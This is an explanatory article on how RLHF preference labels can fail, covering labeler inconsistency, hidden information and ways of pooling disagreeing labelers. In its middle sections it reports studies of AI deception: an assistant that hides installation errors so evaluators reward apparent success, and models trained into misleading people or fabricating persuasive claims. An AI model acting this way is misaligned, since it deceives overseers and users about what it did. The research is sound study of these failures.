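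### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers have studied the first two problems for about sixty years, and *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their findings to labeling. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Adding an "I don't know" option can change survey results greatly.

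A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. People choose differently when they read about a 90 per cent survival rate than when they read about a 10 per cent mortality rate. They may also choose A over B but give B the higher score on a numerical scale. In these cases the labeler does care about something, but their answer depends on how and when someone asks.

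Labelers can also interpret the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each can consistently apply a firm preference, so the labels look reliable even though they measure different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests, all of which ask the same question twice in some form.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
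|---|---|
| Same item on another day | Non-attitude |
| Same content in different words | Constructed preference |
| Same pair in the opposite order | Careless answering |
| Different items about the same value | No coherent position, or a real view that hasn't settled |

None of these tests detects a labeler who consistently misreads the criteria. Researchers have to find such misreadings by interviewing labelers or checking whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

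### Two datasets of repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM people rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM 20 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36 per cent of 673 pairs were. The median PRISM labeler was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs, which is compatible with the overall 20 per cent only if a minority of more consistent labelers supplied most of the pairs.

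In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes and one as a real but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model; the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

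The 25 non-attitudes are 57 per cent of the conflicting ratings, not of all ratings. The researchers also based the classification partly on content. They counted a large swing in the rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because they saw no plausible reason to have a preference about it.

PluriHarms tested the effect of wording. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words, yet 17 per cent of the 281 pairs of harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other pairs one prompt was clearly worse, but labelers rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points 8 per cent of the time. These rates come from only seven pairs of prompts and could be quite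 different for other material.

To see whether inconsistency affects combined labels, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each labeler, dividing the variance of the person's ratings within a theme of harm by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. The half of labelers with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract describes it as the shift from removing inconsistent labelers. If both groups gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

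Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent labelers flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five labelers. Compared with panels drawn from all labelers, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11.

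These results show that the choice of labelers matters, but not that the consistent ones are right. A labeler who sees that one prompt about weapons is harmless and another is dangerous will have a higher ratio than one who judges both dangerous. The more consistent half may therefore just be stricter. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predict inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

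### Repeated comparisons

A labeler in a generous mood might rate every response 20 points higher and still prefer the same response in every pair, so unstable ratings don't imply unstable comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests the stability of comparisons directly. Ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of pairs. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may not be reversals, since people could also answer "about the same".

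An agreement rate of 68 per cent can arise in very different ways. If labelers have a favourite in every pair and pick it 80 per cent of the time, their two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they instead have a firm preference in 36 per cent of pairs and choose at random in the rest, the answers agree with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × ½ = 0.68. Every label carries some information in the first case, but almost two thirds carry none in the second.

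A third session wouldn't help to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict three identical answers 52 per cent of the time. Their predictions first differ with a fourth session, when the predicted chances of four identical answers are 41 and 44 per cent. Developers who collect one label per pair cannot tell the accounts apart from the labels alone.

### Is a choice made 75 per cent of the time good enough?

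One reply is that this variation across contexts matters little, because a labeler who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference of known strength, which choice models such as Bradley–Terry can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such labels can be reasonable when the labeler is weighing legitimate considerations that vary with the context, but they object that the same percentage can arise in other ways.

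A labeler might always pick the answer on the left. If the interface shows A on the left 75 per cent of the time, A wins 75 per cent of the comparisons. Randomising the order would reveal the problem by bringing the figure down to 50 per cent. It is harder to correct for a labeler who always picks the more confident answer, because the tone is part of the response and stays the same wherever the response appears.

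The reply works better for non-attitudes, because random choices average out if each pair has enough labels. Systematic errors don't.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a more elaborate noise model, such as one with a separate error rate for each labeler, would not be enough because the problems need different remedies. They say a developer should discard or downweight non-attitudes, but should reword the question if its wording determines the answer. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

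*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a labeler's state may also affect the label. The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is fixed. If, for example, labelers become more lenient towards the end of a shift, that probability changes during the day. Datasets typically record only the prompt, the responses and the choice, so nobody can check afterwards whether this happened.

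Repeating some questions is a cheap first check on whether a labeler's answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 labels, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per labeler. That is enough to catch a labeler who answers almost at random on a wide scale, but it gives only a rough estimate of consistency on comparisons. With 20 repeats, a labeler whose true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 68 per cent could easily score anywhere from 50 to 85 per cent.

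### Rewarding the appearance of success

A labeler with firm preferences can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see part of the trajectory. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that installs software while the labeler reads only the log. The assistant can run the installation normally or suppress its error messages. It can also skip the installation, which leaves the same empty log as a failed installation with the errors suppressed.

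Suppose a labeler who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it skipped the step. The labeler also assumes that any success message comes from a normal installation. The possibilities, with invented returns, are as follows.

| What happened | Log | True return | Labeler's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal installation succeeds | Success | 10 | 10 |
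| Installation with errors suppressed succeeds | Success | 9 | 10 |
| Normal installation fails | Error | −5 | −5 |
| Installation with errors suppressed fails | Empty | −6 | −1.2 |
| No installation | Empty | 0 | −1.2 |

If the probability of a choice is the logistic function of the difference in estimated return, the labeler would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent if the labeler could see everything.

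If installations succeed half the time, a policy of installing normally has an average return of 2.5, both in truth and as it appears to the labeler. Suppressing errors has a true average of 1.5 but appears to have one of 4.4, so training favours it. Training would favour the normal policy only if the labeler believed that more than 83 per cent of empty logs hid a failure. In Lang and colleagues' own version of the example, a simulated agent switched from hiding errors to installing normally exactly where their theory predicted.

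*Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy looks better than the truly best policy because the labeler overestimates it more. *Overjustification* occurs when a policy gives up some true return to stop the labeler from underestimating it. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and leaves an empty log, but a suspicious labeler who sees an empty log gives success only a 10 per cent chance and so values the log at 1. If producing a long, unwanted log reduces the true return to 8 but proves that the installation worked, the policy learns to produce it.

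Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on incomplete observations selects a policy that is worse than the best one. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that each state always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals the labeler's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, so the labeler must overestimate that policy more or underestimate it less than the best one. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, the extra error must be at least as large as the loss in true return. In the example, the extra error is 2.9 and the loss is 1.

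Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model but has the same problem, because it fits its implicit reward to the same misinformed choices. Lang and colleagues extend their argument to this method.

### Modelling what the labeler can't see

An algorithm could correct for the missing information if it were given what the labeler believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated labelers in four small settings. The standard method found the best policy in none of them, while the version given the labeler's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not contain enough information to guarantee it.

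The installation example shows how information can be missing even with unlimited comparisons. The labeler never suspects that a success message came from an installation with errors suppressed, so they would make the same choices whether that outcome was worth 9 or 900. If it was worth 900, the best policy would be to suppress errors every time. Even perfect knowledge of the labeler's beliefs wouldn't help distinguish the two values. In practice, those beliefs are also unknown and vary between people.

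Sometimes the learner is the one with incomplete information. A chatbot, for example, has access to a user's words but not to the user's goals or beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an algorithm that estimates such hidden states and then learns rewards from comparisons. The algorithm keeps a probability for each possible state and updates them all after every observation, using a learned model of the environment.

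Their bound on the error in the learned reward has separate terms for the number of comparisons and for mistakes in the learned model. More comparisons reduce only the first. Someone who has 100,000 labels but a poor model of what users want would therefore do better to improve the model than to collect more labels. A further term comes from a correction that keeps the estimate stable.

The proof requires the environment to forget its past quickly, so that mistakes about hidden states don't build up. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical. The condition is

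(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6. The delivery car does not meet this condition, because it can never reach the same next cell from two distant cells, so its κ_P is zero. The theorem may suit a conversation in which a user's state changes a lot at random, but it excludes many ordinary navigation tasks.

### Learning to persuade

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent can affect what the labeler sees only by changing the state of the environment. A language model can also give the labeler arguments for its answer. If labelers find a wrong answer convincing, training makes such answers more probable.

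Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people had three minutes to decide which was right. In one version, the researchers trained the model using a reward model fitted to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbots' responses. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. After training, people accepted wrong answers 70.2 per cent of the time, up from 46.7 per cent.

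*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious flaws in this study. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model in training was given stories so heavily shortened that about 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

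Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, though the original result also depended on other details.

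They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other versions, so they haven't shown that ordinary training never misleads people. They accept that the incentive exists and say it has caused problems in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. The original experiment is best understood as a case of partial observability. It shows what can happen when the source of reward can't check the facts, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in normal training.

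Other experiments support the general concern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80 per cent. In a marketplace-based test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Because that reward targets persuasion directly, labelers' comparisons may well have a weaker effect.

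### Giving labelers more information

If labelers reward mistakes because they can't see them, giving them more time, context and tools might help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training reward models on labels collected in three ways. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

| What labelers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
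| Guidance on what to look for as well | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The same people labeled a different set of pairs each time. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 may only reflect differences between the sets. The gain of 3.2 from the full protocol is much more convincing. These scores measure how well a reward model judges responses, so they don't show directly that a policy trained with it would mislead people less.

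To judge a step in a task, labelers also need to see enough of what happens next. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) examines how a judge scores the steps of a long task. When the judge could see only the earlier steps, it gave opening a microwave a score of 0.20 and putting an object down too early a score of 0.79. When it could see the whole trajectory, in which the agent used the microwave to heat a mug, the score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76. On average across trajectories, seeing the later steps moved each action by 3.3 places in the ranking.

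Better information cannot settle every comparison. Labelers can use a search engine to find a wrong date or a test to find that a program fails, but they cannot use either to determine whether a neutral answer about a public figure is fair or evasive.

### Models as labelers

Models are cheaper than people and can judge the same pair many times, but averaging their judgments is not enough to remove their mistakes, as Chawla, Thompson and Young show in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026). They had seven models each compare every pair of items in sets of 50, judging which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options.

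A model of choice can give each item a fixed score and add independent noise to the scores in each comparison. In such a model, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, the rate at which A beats C must be at least the higher of those two rates. This requirement is weaker than the Bradley–Terry model's, and the earlier labeler with preferences of 60, 70 and 72 per cent meets it.

In nearly every case, the models violated this rule far more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

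Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Repeating the comparisons would only confirm this cycle. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking.

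The rankings don't always represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one, which reflects confusion about a fact. The researchers also can't rule out that correlated errors on related items make one ranking look like several. The models compared jokes, people, cities and isotopes rather than the pairs of responses that developers use in training, where cycles may be more or less common.

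Labels produced by models seem to benefit from human guidance. When Liu and colleagues used models alone to filter comparisons, the reward model's score rose by only 0.1. Showing the models similar examples that people had labeled added another 0.9.

### From choices to values

A label can record a stable and informed preference and still be a poor guide to what someone values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A patient may know exactly what both answers say and still prefer the comforting one every time, whatever the wording, so repeating the question would only make the developer more confident in the wrong objective.

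Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks for one. If so, better measurement can't uncover a fixed set of values, because asking helps create the preference. Their data support this for greetings and for ambiguous answers, but an unstable choice need not come from an unstable value. Someone can care deeply about honesty and still change their mind about whether a particular answer is evasive.

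One could instead ask the patient a month later which advice had helped. That would capture some consequences that an immediate choice misses, but it would take much longer, and the patient would know the results of following only one of the two answers.

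## Pooling comparisons from labelers who disagree

Labelers with stable and informed preferences can still disagree. The usual loss doesn't depend on who made each choice, so training treats a thousand people's comparisons as if they came from one inconsistent person.

Suppose 60 per cent of labelers rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and every pair gets the same number of labels. The table shows the percentage of labelers who prefer the response in each row.

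| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives B the highest score, 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. The model implies that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, though only 40 per cent of labelers prefer B to A. More labels wouldn't fix this, because the fit already uses the exact percentages.

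Training can then magnify the small gap between A and B. If all three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, DPO with β = 0.1 makes B 21 times as likely as A.

### The Borda count

The fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the average win probabilities in the last column. The Borda count, a voting rule, also gives this order. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Among 100 labelers, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. Dividing by 200 gives the averages in the table.

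Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count whenever labels depend on *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity. The proof assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

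Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. At the lowest loss, the model's average win probability for each response equals the observed average. B's fitted probabilities are 58 per cent against A and 82 per cent against C, which average to the 70 per cent in the table. Since a higher score always means a higher fitted average, the response with the highest observed average must have the highest score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the identity between fitted and observed averages in 1929, in work on tournament results.

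*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's policy also follows the Borda count. Developers can therefore end up using a particular voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences, as An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

B may well be the better choice, since it is everybody's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40 per cent. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and critics complain that this rewards bland responses over ones that some people love and others hate. The rankings alone can't determine which response is better because they don't show how strong the preferences are. B is better on average if the majority barely distinguishes A from B and the minority finds A useless, but A is better if the majority finds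 B useless and the minority is happy with any of the three.

When there are only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from wealthy families, so they prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but could greatly harm poorer students.

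The Borda count also gives labelers a reason to lie. In the example, if just over a third of the majority pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall below A's 60 per cent and A would come first.

### The effect of which pairs labelers see

If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same pool, the Borda count of a response y is

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) Pr(y ≻ z),

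where D(z) is the share of the pool that consists of response z, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as ½. In the example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Otherwise A does. The winner can therefore change although no labeler has changed their mind.

Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. If the pool contains enough paraphrases of C, B comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, which requires choosing a way to measure similarity.

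The way developers prepare labels can also affect the ranking. Many take a majority vote on each pair and discard the margin. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these votes produces the Copeland ranking, which orders responses by how many rivals each one beats. If A beats two rivals and B beats one, A ranks above B whatever the mix of pairs.

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. A more capable reward model doesn't solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from preferences that no single score can fit. A more detailed representation of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it lets the model distinguish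 responses that form a cycle. In the paper's experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A reward model that is too simple can contradict a unanimous preference. If every labeler prefers one response to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred response higher. But Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this ranking can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, because weights that fit the other comparisons may put the unanimous pair in the wrong order.

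### How often labelers disagree

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured disagreement in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 per cent of pairs.

Jha first compared crowdworkers with experts on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels to 23.6 per cent of these pairs, counting ties as a separate label, and chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent. Across all the pairs, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, depending on how Jha resolved disagreements within a group. In MT-Bench, another dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5 per cent of 246 comparable cases.

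These figures show that the labels depend on who makes them, but much of the difference may have nothing to do with expertise. Suppose that on every pair, 80 per cent of people, expert or not, prefer the same response. Two groups of two people would still choose opposite winners by chance on 11 per cent of the pairs where each group agrees internally.

There is some evidence that crowdworkers and experts differ systematically. Jha also asked three language models to judge the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who replaces human labelers with a model may therefore favour one group's preferences over another's.

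The six models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. But changing the group moved their win rates by about 2 points, enough to change the order when models are close. Jha estimates that at least one model would change place 28 per cent of the time in a ranking of six and 86 per cent of the time in a ranking of ten. A stable ranking is also weak evidence of how the choice of group affects training, which uses the labels one at a time.

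### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far pooled comparisons can lead a policy away from what people want on average. They give each labeler a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that

Pr(x ≻ y) = logistic( k × (u(x) − u(y)) ),

where k determines how reliably labelers pick the response they value more. A method's *distortion* is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method could lose half the available utility.

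Distortion arises because the logistic function levels off. Suppose its steepness is k = 5, and 2.5 per cent of labelers value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but it moves the probability of a choice away from one half by only about 39 times as much. The majority is 39 times as large, so the two effects cancel and every response wins half its comparisons. The pooled labels therefore don't distinguish A from the others, although its average utility is 0.025 and theirs is about 0.01. With many responses to choose from, a method would almost certainly pick one of the others and get about 2.5 times less utility on average.

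Gölz and colleagues prove that if each labeler makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

R = (k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

when there are many responses. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, two-stage methods and DPO have a distortion of at most R². For large k, their distortion is at least about k, or twice that of Nash learning.

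| k | Chance that a response worth 1 beats one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper bound for two-stage methods and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as labelers become more reliable, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are. If labelers always choose the option they prefer, as in the 60–40 example, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

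When the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the distortion of two-stage methods and DPO can grow exponentially with k, while Nash learning keeps the same bound. For a numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' example, take k = 10 and three responses.

| Response | Utility for most labelers | Utility for one labeler in 5,000 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
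| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

Z is the best response, but the reference policy almost never gives it and the policy can't move far enough to change that, so the choice is effectively between X and Y. Suppose nearly all the labels compare X or Y with Z. X beats Z about 22 times in 100,000, and Y beats Z about 25 times because of the tiny minority. Y gets the higher score, so the policy switches to Y, even though its average utility is 1/500 of X's. Nash learning compares X and Y directly, and X wins 73 per cent of the time.

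This example requires a large mismatch between the responses labelers see and those the reference policy gives. In practice, developers often collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion of two-stage methods can be in that case. Their results are a strong argument against assuming that pooling is harmless, but a developer can't use them to determine how much utility would be lost by pooling the comparisons in a particular dataset.

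Maximising average utility is also a debatable goal. It requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and it allows large losses for a few people in exchange for small gains for many.

### Why pairwise labels hide the types of labeler

A developer who knew which labelers wanted what could choose a different way to combine their preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that pairwise labels can't provide this information if each labeler makes only one comparison, however many labelers there are.

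Suppose half the labelers like short answers and the other half like long ones equally strongly. Each answer in every pair then wins 50 per cent of the time. The labels would look the same if nobody cared about length. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises a similar question about whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between labelers or ties that a forced choice has hidden.

Asking labelers to pick the best of three answers can show whether they disagree or have no preference. Suppose a labeler who likes short answers gives scores of 2, 0 and −2 to a short, a medium and a long answer, and one who likes long answers gives the opposite scores. Each picks an answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Together they choose the short answer 44 per cent of the time, the medium one 12 per cent and the long one 44 per cent. Labelers with no preference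 would choose each a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that, with unlimited labelers, one such choice from each is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that a labeler's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness, and that only the weights differ between people. The answers must also vary enough in those features, which answers people see must not depend on their preferences, and the distribution must not have too many extreme weights. Real preferences may not fit this description, and the researchers leave more general reward models as an open question.

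Another solution is to collect several comparisons from each labeler and record who made them. In the example, suppose each person compares the short answer with the medium one and then the medium with the long. People who care about length would favour the shorter answer both times or the longer answer both times in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for people who don't. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per labeler can be enough to identify the distribution of types under certain conditions. Working out one person's exact preferences takes far more comparisons, because the number needed grows with the number of features. Neither approach works if a dataset discards the labelers' identities. Jha notes that HelpSteer2, another public dataset, does not include them.

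Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated labelers of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of a model. It estimates the probability that each labeler belongs to each type from how well each copy explains that labeler's choices. It then trains every copy with DPO, giving more weight to the labelers who probably belong to its type, and repeats both steps. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the best copy for each type preferred the right response.

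| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO with pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO with three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate policies, types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to performance with known types remained. The theorem guarantees that the information exists in unlimited data, but not that an algorithm will find it in a real dataset.

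### Other ways to combine preferences

Even complete information about labelers would not determine how to combine their preferences. The table applies several rules to the original example, in which 60 per cent rank the responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. To compare outcomes for the worst-off group, we assume that everyone's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.

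| Rule | Answer | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | Pooled comparisons |
| Nash learning | A | Pooled comparisons |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A a third of the time, B otherwise | Each group's utilities |
| Follow a randomly chosen labeler | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Each labeler's preferences |
| Separate policies | A for the majority, B for the minority | Labelers' types and the user's type |

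Nash learning is the easiest alternative to adopt because it works with ordinary pairwise labels, and it also has the best guarantee for average utility. But when one response beats all the others, it always gives that response, so the minority here gets its last choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a single model that estimates a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context may matter. They tested this on a dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict, and penalising uncertain scores made the model much less likely to prefer answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training. Since one pairwise label per person can't in general identify the distribution of preferences, the estimated spread depends partly on the model's assumptions. Developers also have to decide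 how heavily to penalise uncertainty.

Protecting the worst-off group requires more information, and a very small group can determine the result. If the rule uses each group's utility, a group that dislikes every response can dominate. Chidambaram and colleagues instead measure how far each group falls short of what its own best policy would give it. In a test with simulated labelers from four countries, the largest shortfall was 1.73 with their method and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a compromise that maximises average utility but limits how much any person or group can lose. Someone still has to set that limit, and they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

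Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, following a randomly chosen labeler removes the incentive to lie. Each group also gets its way in proportion to its size. But the rule never picks a compromise that is everybody's second choice, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their first.

Training a separate policy for each type of labeler avoids the compromise if there are only a few types and the system can tell which one a user belongs to. Separate policies can also reinforce what people already believe, and Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit personalisation for this reason. They suit questions of taste, such as how long an answer should be. They don't work for deciding who should receive a donated kidney, one of the cases that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, because a single decision has to apply to people who disagree about it.
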